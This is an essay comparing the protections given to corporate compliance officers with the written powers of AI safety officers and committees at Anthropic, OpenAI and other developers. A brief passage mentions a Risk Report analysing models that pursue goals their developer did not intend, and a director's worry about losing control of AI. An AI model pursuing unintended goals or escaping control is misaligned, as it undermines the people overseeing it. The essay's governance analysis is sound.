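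Before 2022, New York's whistleblower statute protected only employees who raised concerns about health care fraud or a danger to public health and safety, according to Mufson, Levin and colleagues' *New York Expands Whistleblower Law*. Since January 26, 2022, it has also covered anyone who tells a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law, rule or regulation (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740*, 2022). A CCO who confronted the CEO today would have a much better case than Sullivan did, although a part-owner with five titles might still have to show that he counted as an employee. A safety officer at an AI developer in New York could also use the law if the company was about to break a statute or endanger public safety, but not if it had only breached its own policy.

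### What federal law gives a dismissed CCO

Two federal statutes protect employees who report securities violations. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars public companies from firing, demoting, threatening or otherwise penalizing an employee for reporting what the employee reasonably believes to be securities violations or certain kinds of fraud. It covers reports made inside the company, where a CCO's warnings usually start. Two former employees of mutual fund advisers brought *Lawson v. FMR*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2014 that Section 806 also covers employees of a public company's private contractors.

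The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers employees more money than Sarbanes-Oxley, including double back pay, and lets them go straight to court. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, they must first complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and can recover only actual losses, according to the ABA Journal's *Whistleblowers aren't protected by Dodd-Frank absent SEC complaint, Supreme Court rules*. However, the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) explains that the Court rejected a broader reading that would have included employees who report only to their employer.

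A CCO's job is to raise problems with managers and then with the board, but a CCO whom the CEO fires between those two steps has no protection under Dodd-Frank. Telling the SEC first is safest, but it would ruin the CCO's working relationship with everyone else in the company if it came out. The SEC's rules on whistleblower rewards, however, encourage compliance officers to tell the company first. A compliance officer generally cannot collect a reward without first giving the company 120 days to deal with the problem, unless waiting would risk serious harm or the company is obstructing an investigation.

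At a publicly traded AI developer, section 806 would protect a safety officer who complained that the company had misled investors about its safeguards, but not one who complained only that the safeguards were too weak, if the company had described them honestly. Lawmakers have begun to write separate whistleblower laws for AI staff.

### Fourteen years of *Murray v. UBS*

Even a strong claim under section 806 can take a long time. Trevor Murray was not a compliance officer, but he had a duty similar to a CCO's. He wrote research for the bank UBS on securities backed by commercial mortgages and had to certify that his reports were independent. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant his reports. UBS dismissed him about a month after the second complaint, saying it was cutting costs.

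In a section 806 case, the employee must first prove that the complaint was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A jury found for Murray on both questions and awarded him $903,300, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the verdict in 2022 because the judge had not required him to prove that UBS intended to retaliate. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), holding that an employee must show worse treatment because of the complaint but does not have to show hostility.

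This helped CCOs, because executives rarely put in writing that they resent a warning. But in the Second Circuit's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), two of three judges threw out the verdict again for a different reason. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority held that a complaint must actually have helped to cause the dismissal. For example, if a complaint only leads a company to ask its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before firing someone, it has affected the process but has not helped to cause the dismissal. Appeals courts in most other parts of the country had used the broader wording, though the majority noted that none of them had been reviewing jury instructions.

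Murray asked the Supreme Court to step in a second time, and it refused on November 24, 2025 (Claims Journal, *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award*, 2025). By then, nearly fourteen years after UBS dismissed him, he had won before a jury and a unanimous Supreme Court but still had no award. A CEO who wants to silence a CCO before next month's launch has little to fear from litigation that takes this long. The fund rule instead stops a dismissal before it happens, and the CCO doesn't have to prove anyone's motive.

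### The EU's data protection officers

European law protects a similar officer in most industries. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, as must companies that monitor people or process sensitive data on a large scale. Article 38(3) bars the employer from telling the officer how to do the job and from dismissing or penalizing the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Article 38(6) allows the officer to have other duties only if they create no conflict of interest. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in *X-FAB Dresden* that a conflict exists if the officer also decides why and how the company processes personal data, a test under which Sullivan's five titles would have been hard to defend.

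The ban on instructions goes further than anything in Rule 38a-1. The GDPR is weaker on dismissal, however, because the employer doesn't need anyone's consent. It can dismiss the officer, give a reorganization as the reason and leave the officer to dispute that in court, much as UBS did with Murray. EU countries may add stricter protection. In Germany, a company that must have a data protection officer can dismiss its own employee from the post only for a serious reason, though the reason need not relate to data protection. Leistritz, a company that had dismissed its officer in a restructuring, challenged this rule, and the Court of Justice upheld it in 2022. The court added that a country's rules must not prevent a company from removing an officer who is incompetent or has a conflict of interest. Under Rule 38a-1, a fund board could remove such an officer immediately.

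### Personal liability

The government can also penalize a CCO personally. Thomas Haider was CCO of MoneyGram, a money transfer company, until 2008. Swindlers had used some of its outlets to collect money from their victims, and prosecutors alleged that Haider could have closed those outlets but didn't, even though MoneyGram's fraud department had given him strong evidence against them. The Treasury fined him $1 million in 2014. He argued that the money-laundering law put the duty only on the company, but a federal judge disagreed in 2016. In 2017 he settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transfer companies, and accepted responsibility for failing to close particular outlets.

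The SEC's internal disagreement over charging CCOs became public in 2015, when the agency settled with the CCOs of two investment advisers. The case against BlackRock's CCO concerned the firm's lack of a policy on a fund manager's outside business. The other CCO worked for SFX, a small firm whose president had stolen from its clients. Commissioner Daniel Gallagher voted against both settlements. He argued that Rule 206(4)-7 requires the adviser to adopt and implement policies, and that the SEC was treating that duty as the CCO's own. He warned that CCOs would conclude they should avoid taking ownership of their firm's policies. Commissioner Luis Aguilar replied that the SEC rarely charged CCOs, that most of those it did charge had also held other jobs at the firm, and that CCOs who did their work competently and in good faith had no reason to be afraid.

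The SEC's 2003 release partly supports each side. The SEC wrote that the title of CCO doesn't by itself make someone a supervisor, answerable for failing to supervise other staff. But it also wanted CCOs to have "full responsibility and authority" to develop and enforce the policies. Later in 2015, its head of enforcement, Andrew Ceresney, said that the SEC charged CCOs who took part in misconduct, obstructed its staff, or showed a "wholesale failure" to do their job. Hardly anyone objects to the first two grounds, but the third is disputed because a failure can look wholesale in hindsight when the CCO had few staff and no control over the budget.

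McDonald's shareholders sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, alleging that he had ignored widespread sexual harassment there and taken part in it. In January 2023, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery held that corporate officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. The duty covers matters within an officer's own area, and officers breach it only by acting in bad faith, for example by consciously ignoring signs of wrongdoing. Most officers' areas are limited, but a CCO's is likely to be the whole company.

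The practical threat is smaller than it sounds. On March 1, 2023, Laster dismissed the entire suit, including the claims against Fairhurst, because the board normally decides whether to sue an officer. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit on Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) notes that the dismissal raises questions about the January ruling's weight as precedent. If that ruling stands, it gives a CCO good reason to tell the directors everything, since they will usually decide whether the company sues.

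Supporters of liability can argue that it gives a CCO something to fear besides the CEO. A CCO who could lose a career by approving a bad decision has a reason to refuse, and one the CEO can understand. If the CEO is also liable, a written warning from the CCO carries more weight because the CEO cannot later claim ignorance. Critics can object that fear of liability may also lead CCOs to define their jobs more narrowly, write memos mainly to protect themselves, or leave for safer work, and that it may deter good candidates from applying.

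The effect of personal liability depends largely on what the officer had the power to do. If the allegations were right, Haider had the power to close the outlets and the evidence to justify it, so holding him responsible gave his successors a reason to use that power. Fining a CCO who could only advise gives the next one a reason to record their objections, but the company may go ahead anyway. The same is probably true of AI safety officers. It is reasonable to hold an officer who can block a release responsible for approving it, but without that power, or without protection from dismissal, personal liability would mostly encourage careful record-keeping.

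## Anthropic's responsible scaling officer measured against the compliance criteria

As written, Anthropic's policy probably lets its responsible scaling officer (RSO) block the release of a model, a power that neither the Sentencing Guidelines nor Rule 38a-1 gives a CCO. But the policy doesn't stop the CEO from replacing an officer who uses that power. So far, company founders have held the post, which partly makes up for the missing protection but also creates problems.

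### Six duties and a joint decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current text, makes the RSO responsible for implementing the policy and lists six duties:

1. Propose updates to the policy as needed.
2. Approve "relevant" decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.
3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
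4. Oversee the policy's implementation, including "the allocation of sufficient resources".
5. Receive and address reports of possible noncompliance.
6. Make judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.

Most CCOs would find the work on contracts, reports and implementation familiar. Few approve products, and none has final authority to interpret the law.

The responsible scaling officer (RSO) makes their biggest regular decision every three to six months, when Anthropic completes a Risk Report. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues, and usually some outsiders, check it for gaps and weak arguments. The draft and the comments then go to the CEO and the RSO, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments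 to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Including the comments is a good rule because it lets directors see which objections the two executives rejected.

Judging these reports takes a lot of technical knowledge. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than sixty pages on a single threat, that models with goals their developer didn't intend might do harm in high-stakes settings. It also includes Claude's review of that analysis. A lawyer with a good compliance record would struggle to find the weak step in such an argument.

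The RSP has no tiebreaker if the CEO wants to go ahead and the RSO doesn't. The most natural reading is that both must approve, so either can block. The RSO's separate duty to approve deployment decisions supports that reading. A CEO could argue, however, that the two make one decision together and that the more senior person prevails when they disagree.

The officer's power is also less clear between Risk Reports, which Anthropic doesn't publish with every new model. If Anthropic publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those already analyzed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the RSP doesn't require the CEO and the RSO to approve the analysis first. An officer who learned ten days before a launch that the new model could help someone make a virus would have to rely on the duty to approve "relevant" deployment decisions, and the RSP doesn't define "relevant".

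### When the board, the trustees or outsiders come in

The board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, Anthropic might find that a model makes a biological attack somewhat more likely, but that rivals already sell models that do the same, so holding this one back would prevent very little. Anthropic would then be justifying a danger it has acknowledged, so it is sensible to involve more people. But the RSO interprets whether the argument played a "major" role, and can therefore use the rule to involve the directors or avoid them by calling the argument minor.

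Anthropic's duty to get outside review also depends on definitions. It applies to any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". The RSO, the CEO, the board or the LTBT can each declare a report significantly redacted, so the two executives don't have sole control over that decision. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which is roughly that AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

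In November 2026 that second definition became awkward to apply. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points to two Anthropic documents. On November 9 the company judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. On November 10 it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build. Zinner thinks both can be true, but in that case it is unclear whether a redacted Risk Report on Mythos 5.2 would require an outside review. The RSO decides whether it does, and the outside reviewers would be reviewing the RSO's own risk assessment.

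The RSO also has a say in changing the rules. If the CEO and the RSO must both agree before proposing an amendment to the board, an RSO who is blocking a release can also refuse to propose the amendment that would permit it. This is an advantage over most company rules, which executives can usually rewrite without asking compliance. But a board that can amend a voluntary policy can presumably also remove the requirement that the RSO agree to proposals.

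### More authority, less written access

The 2023 policy required the officer to report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust every quarter but gave the officer no approval power. Anthropic expanded the officer's duties in version 2.0 (October 2024). Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the officer approved training and deployment decisions and had to notify the board promptly of any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm.

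The officer's listed duties no longer include notifying the board. In version 3.4, Anthropic commits as a company ("we") to notify the board of serious breaches, update it every quarter on reports of noncompliance, and regularly brief the LTBT. The RSO may well still do all of this in practice, but the company could send its general counsel instead and still comply with the policy.

In 2023, the responsible scaling officer (RSO) had their own scheduled meeting with the directors four times a year and could raise bad news there without the meeting itself drawing attention. The 2026 RSO has far more authority, but the only message to the board that the policy assigns to the officer is one sent jointly with the CEO after both have approved a Risk Report. A company can lose its credit under the 2010 exception in the Sentencing Guidelines over this difference in board access.

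### A founder as the officer

Both known holders of the post, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, are co-founders of Anthropic who also had other senior jobs. Kaplan, the chief science officer, is the last known appointee. The RSP doesn't name the officer, set a term or oblige Anthropic to announce a change.

A typical CCO is a hired manager who needs the salary and will one day need a reference. Kaplan, as a co-founder, is in a much stronger position. He can call a director whenever he likes, he is probably rich enough to quit, and investors would want to know why he left. Anthropic also gives 50.1% of the general votes to a company whose members are the seven co-founders, including Kaplan.

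Driving a founder out could also reduce the CEO's control by bringing the company closer to being run by its trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the trustees will run the company once enough founders have left.

There are two reasons not to rely on this too much. The CEO could give the RSO title to someone else and keep Kaplan at the company as chief science officer. And Joseph Sullivan said he had a stake in his hedge fund firm, but its majority owner still fired him.

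A founder has more standing as responsible scaling officer (RSO) but is less separate from the work he oversees. A chief science officer leads research that goes into the models, and as RSO he must judge whether those models are safe enough to release. Holding both roles would probably fail a test like the EU's for data protection officers, since a chief science officer presumably helps decide which models the company builds and how.

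Owning company shares could also weaken an RSO's independence. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares in its public offering at $83 each. If an RSO owned 10 million shares and a delayed launch cut the share price by 5%, the officer would lose $41.5 million on paper, probably far more than any bonus a CEO could withhold. Having independent directors approve the officer's salary, as Rule 38a-1 requires at funds, would do almost nothing to offset an incentive of that size. Shares also give their owner a reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company, but that reason is weaker than it should be because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares.

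The case for making a founder the responsible scaling officer is similar to the SEC's case for letting a fund's CCO work for the fund's adviser, since Kaplan is about as well informed as an officer can be. But because such a CCO has a conflict of interest, the SEC gave the fund's independent directors control over the CCO's appointment, pay and removal. Anthropic's policy has no such rules for its responsible scaling officer.

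The Sentencing Guidelines distinguish between a senior person with overall responsibility for a compliance program and the person who runs it from day to day, who must have direct access to the board. Kaplan looks much more like the first. When Anthropic appointed him, it also advertised for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the teams that carry out the policy. That job is closer to a CCO's, but the RSP gives whoever holds it no rights.

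If Anthropic's next RSO is a hired manager rather than a founder, that person will have the same six duties and will still make the decision jointly with the CEO, but will lack a founder's votes and have much less reason to feel safe saying no.

### Reporting a breach of the policy

A responsible scaling officer relies on what other people report. By 2024, Anthropic had an anonymous channel for reporting noncompliance. Employees could use it from their own devices, even after leaving the company, and received a password so they could log in later and answer questions. The channel couldn't keep an employee anonymous if only that person could have written the report. Reports went by default to the responsible scaling officer, who was then McCandlish. Employees who didn't trust him could report to the board instead, where the contact was Daniela Amodei.

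She was a director but also the company's president, so an employee who suspected that the RSO had given in to pressure from the top executives would have had to report it to one of those executives.

The current rules are better. Staff must be able to choose who receives their report, and the choices must include the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't answer to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, take "appropriate and proportional" corrective action if the report proves correct, and keep a record. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

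The board also gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company has rejected. A single rejected report means little, but if five concern the same team, directors can ask why.

The RSP doesn't name an investigator. Since the RSO has a duty to "address" reports, the RSO probably does much of the investigating. The RSO also approves releases and interprets the policy, so a complaint that a release broke the policy will often be about the RSO's own decision. When a report concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board, but that member doesn't have to be independent. Daniela Amodei, who now chairs the board, would qualify, and so would the CEO. The RSP has no matching rule for reports about the CEO.

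A separate document, the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, contains the details. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, stresses that this document covers only suspected breaches of the RSP, and that other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic had not published. AIWI also found that research partners and outside evaluators seem able to use the channel.

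The RSO's closest equivalent to removal protection is Anthropic's promise to protect people who report breaches. An RSO who reported the CEO for ignoring the policy would presumably be covered. But Anthropic would also decide whether a dismissal was retaliation or a reorganization, and the difference can be hard to prove afterwards, as Trevor Murray's fourteen years in court against UBS show.

Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures of its responsible scaling policy. The reviewer could notice a missing approval, but the review doesn't cover whether the approvals were wise.

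### The five features compared

None of the US criteria binds Anthropic here, but they are a useful measure because the people who wrote them had seen executives get around compliance staff. The table compares only written rules.

| Feature | US criteria | RSP version 3.4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Rule 38a-1(a)(4)(i)–(ii): the board, including most independent directors, approves the appointment; removal needs board approval. Prosecutors ask who decides on discipline. Guidelines: no requirement. | Section 4, item 1: Anthropic will "maintain the position". No rule on who appoints or removes the officer, and no term. | Far below the fund rule |
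| Pay | Rule 38a-1(a)(4)(i): the board, including most independent directors, approves it. Prosecutors ask who sets it. Guidelines: no requirement. | No rule. | Far below the fund rule |
| Reporting line and access | Guidelines §8B2.1(b)(2): direct access to the board. Rule 38a-1(a)(4)(iii)–(iv): a yearly written report and a yearly meeting without managers. Prosecutors ask about both the line and the meetings. | Section 3.4, item 4: the CEO and RSO send their decisions to the board and LTBT. Section 4, item 4: quarterly updates, with no named presenter. No reporting line and no private meeting. | Partly meets the Guidelines; below the fund rule |
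| Authority | Guidelines §8B2.1(b)(2): "appropriate authority". Prosecutors ask whether compliance has ever stopped a deal. Rule 38a-1: no veto. | Section 3.4, item 3: joint final decision with the CEO. Section 4, item 1: approves models, reviews contracts, interprets the policy. | Above all three |
| Resources and information | Guidelines §8B2.1(b)(2): "adequate resources". Prosecutors ask about refused requests and access to data. Rule 38a-1: no budget. | Section 4, item 1: oversees the allocation of "sufficient resources". Section 3.4, items 1–3: receives the experts' draft and colleagues' comments. Section 4, item 4: receives reports of breaches. | Roughly meets the Guidelines |

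The pattern is almost the reverse of the fund rule's. Even the officer's authority to block a release is weaker because the officer has no protection against removal.

The public offering didn't oblige Anthropic to have independent directors set its executives' pay. Nasdaq exempts "controlled companies" from that requirement, and Anthropic is one because its founders hold most of the general votes. Anthropic can still choose to have independent directors set pay.

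The result for resources is generous, because overseeing the allocation of resources is not the same as having a budget. An RSO who needed two more weeks of computing time to repeat a test might still have to ask the executive who wanted that time for a launch. Prosecutors would want to know how often such requests had been refused.

Information reaches the RSO more reliably, partly because many other people see the same evidence. At least 200 employees must receive the full Risk Report, which makes it harder for anyone to hide a bad result from the RSO or for the RSO to hide one from the company. Before July 2026, all regular-clearance staff received the full report. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material had become very sensitive, and it now gives the rest a version with minimal redactions.

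### Could the trustees, founders or directors protect the officer?

A board can normally overrule a CEO who wants to dismiss a senior officer, but the RSP doesn't require anyone to ask the board first. If the directors learned of a dismissal the next morning, they could reverse it, though the replacement might have signed by then.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most independent of the bodies above the responsible scaling officer (RSO). According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), its power comes from a special class of shares. Those shares carry no claim on profits, so the trustees lose no money if a launch is delayed. If the CEO fired an RSO for refusing to approve a dangerous model, the trustees could replace the directors who had allowed it, and the new board could reinstate the officer or replace the CEO. The threat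 of this is powerful, but the process would be a very slow way to resolve a dispute about a launch planned for the following week.

The trustees may also have less freedom than "a majority of the board" suggests. Sharma notes that one of their seats has additional approval requirements. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold a class of shares that lets them vote on limited matters. These employees might well side with a popular RSO, but they also own stock and may not want to have a launch blocked.

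Outside shareholders can do little to enforce the arrangement. Sharma explains that they can sue over the trust agreement's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that much throughout the case. An investor who bought a tenth of the shares in the public offering would have paid about $9.4 billion and still fallen short, because the threshold also counts voting shares that investors already held. The trustees, the company and the founders' company have separate rights to enforce the agreement, but the RSO does not.

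The trustees can act more quickly by requesting an outside review of a Risk Report, and they must also approve the reviewer. Outside expertise matters because several trustees made their names in fields other than AI. In 2026 Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If the RSO and the CEO gave these trustees conflicting accounts of a model, an outside expert could help them decide whom to believe.

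In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluation group METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's disagreement was therefore public and specific. However, the report came out in August and the review on November 5. A review on that schedule can improve the next decision or embarrass the people who made the last one, but it can't delay a launch.

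The board's safety and risk committee would be the natural place for an RSO to take a dispute. Sharma reports from the filing that the committee helps oversee the safety and security of models. Many companies use their audit committee for such disputes, and under the Guidelines, direct access to a committee can take the place of access to the full board. But the RSP doesn't mention the safety and risk committee, so the officer has no written right to meet it, with or without the CEO present.

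The founders' company is the least predictable of these bodies. It could protect an RSO who is one of its seven members, but the CEO and president are also members. An RSO from outside the founding group would face a voting bloc that includes their boss.

### Who can refuse a release?

Sharma, a critic of Anthropic's structure, asks who can make an AI company miss its revenue target, and whether that decision would survive the CEO's objection. He accepts that the joint decision and the approvals by the board and the LTBT are substantive safeguards, but he finds no way to resolve disagreements among the parties and no one who makes sure that the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds. He wants boards to specify who can override a pause and to require that person to record the reasons before the release. The RSP has no such procedure. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker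 interviewed about the prospectus, said he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board on releases. He also called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

The RSP partly settles who can refuse a release. The CEO can, the RSO probably can, and the board and the LTBT each can when the case depends heavily on what rivals are doing. This matters most when the CEO wants to go ahead, since nobody has to overrule him when he wants to wait. Eadicicco (2026) reports an example of the CEO choosing to wait in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced a pause in general releases of new advanced models.

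Anthropic defends its design mostly by pointing to its board. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this form permits directors to act well but doesn't make them accountable to anyone besides shareholders. The trust is supposed to add that accountability for decisions with consequences far beyond the company. By this reasoning, an RSO needs no special protection, because the officer works under a board that disinterested trustees can replace. Anthropic presented the first RSP and the details of the trust together in September 2023, in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

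That is a serious argument. Rule 38a-1 also leaves the CCO entirely dependent on the directors, and an RSO whom nobody could remove would be dangerous, particularly one with a veto and the power to interpret the policy. But mutual funds already had independent directors in 2003, and executives overruled compliance staff anyway. The SEC responded by connecting the directors with the CCO through private meetings and removal protection.

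Anthropic has an unusually independent way of choosing directors and gives its responsible scaling officer (RSO) unusual authority, but very few written rules connect the two. It could adopt the SEC's remedy by requiring a majority of the trust-elected directors to consent before anyone replaces the RSO. The company has amended its responsible scaling policy eight times, and this change would take about one sentence. Under the current rules, though, the CEO and the RSO would have to propose it.

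## Safety officers at other AI developers and in AI law

OpenAI divides the work of a responsible scaling officer among several people, none of whom can block a release the CEO wants. An agreement with California's attorney general gives that power to a committee of its nonprofit parent's board. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less about who decides on releases, and lawmakers have mostly let the companies choose who does.

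### OpenAI's advisers and the executive who decides

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced a new version on August 18, 2026. The April 2025 version still seems to be in force. OpenAI applied it in September, when *Path to Astra* placed a model at the framework's highest risk level for the first time, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no replacement among the posts from early October to early November.

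OpenAI's head of preparedness has the job that most resembles the RSO's. A job listing described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) put that person in charge of the framework's technical strategy and execution. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post in February 2026, but he moved to other research after about five months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denies disbanding his team and says the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. It is unclear whether anyone still has Scandinaro's old title.

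The vacancy may matter less than it seems, because the framework gives the head of preparedness no role in release decisions. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and safeguards for each launch the framework covers. It can recommend the release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. The CEO or a designee then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The CEO can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

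The CEO or the delegate also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, so a CEO can remove a critic without a dismissal by letting the term expire. The group's main protection is its written record. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. A CEO who overrules the group can't easily hide that from the staff.

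The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework, but again it only makes recommendations. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes to the policy.

OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, which is weaker than requiring it to. Any employee can nominate a safety incident for public disclosure, and if people in the company disagree about publishing it, the group has the final say. That is a real power for an advisory panel, but it applies only after something has gone wrong.

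### The committee that can halt a release

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation under the control of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general supervises charities in the state and could have opposed the change. He agreed not to object in return for the commitments listed in his *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

Several of them concern the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board. It can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. A contract must give it "an effective approval right" over what the commercial company does on safety and security. The commercial company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on those subjects. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the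 commercial board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), said the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee. That role is more active than the one in the Preparedness Framework, under which the committee can review decisions and the full board may reverse them.

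The committee's power is also harder to take away than that of any officer discussed so far. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

The committee's main weakness is its limited access to information. Under the framework, it can require reports from "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or the CEO's delegate. Neither the framework nor the agreement gives the advisory group or the head of preparedness a right to speak to the committee directly. Suppose OpenAI's testers got a worrying result shortly before a launch, the advisory group recommended a delay and the CEO decided to go ahead. The committee would probably know about the launch, since Kolter has testified that it reviews models before release and has formally requested two delays. But it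 might not hear about the advisory group's objection unless the CEO passed it on or Kolter asked. A CCO with direct access under the Sentencing Guidelines could raise the objection with Kolter without going through the CEO.

The agreement requires the commercial company to supply the staff and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter nonprofit control of OpenAI, found no public evidence that anyone works full time on overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. The group also points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter, so outsiders can't tell how much the approval right covers.

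The nonprofit and commercial boards also overlap. Delaware's attorney general required that, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the commercial board, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI met that requirement with about six weeks to spare. In September, Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining both the nonprofit's board and the committee. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, he and Kolter are the only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors who don't also serve the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit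 law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Even a director who serves only the nonprofit has some reason to want OpenAI to prosper, because the nonprofit owns 26% of the business and uses that stake, worth close to $200 billion in September, to fund its charitable work. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable stake to look after.

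None of this protects the staff who would have to bring the committee bad news. Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the committee and the advisory group in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff. The reasons for their dismissal are disputed, but by the time they appealed, the committee could only react to it.

OpenAI's design is therefore nearly the opposite of Anthropic's, because at OpenAI the directors can stop the CEO and the employees who know the most can only advise.

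### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on committees of insiders. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the company's response when a model nears a dangerous level of ability. Examples include its AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, and a Google-wide council on trust and compliance. A CEO can't silence a council by firing one member. But no single member has to answer for a bad decision, and a council can't resign in protest as visibly as an officer can.

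Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, gives the decision to a "leadership team", which may approve a model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. The framework doesn't name a safety officer or reserve a place on the team for one.

xAI went a little further toward individual responsibility. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it planned to assign "risk owners" to areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and it affirmed that employees could take concerns about imminent threats to the government. But a risk owner has one subject, and nobody in the plan has charge of the whole policy.

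At all three companies, a safety specialist who wanted to stop a launch would have to persuade a group of executives. None of the three documents gives that specialist a route to the company's independent directors. Such a route might not help much at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the "internal governance practices" the company uses to make sure it is carried out. The statute doesn't require a safety officer, let alone one with access to the board or protection from dismissal.

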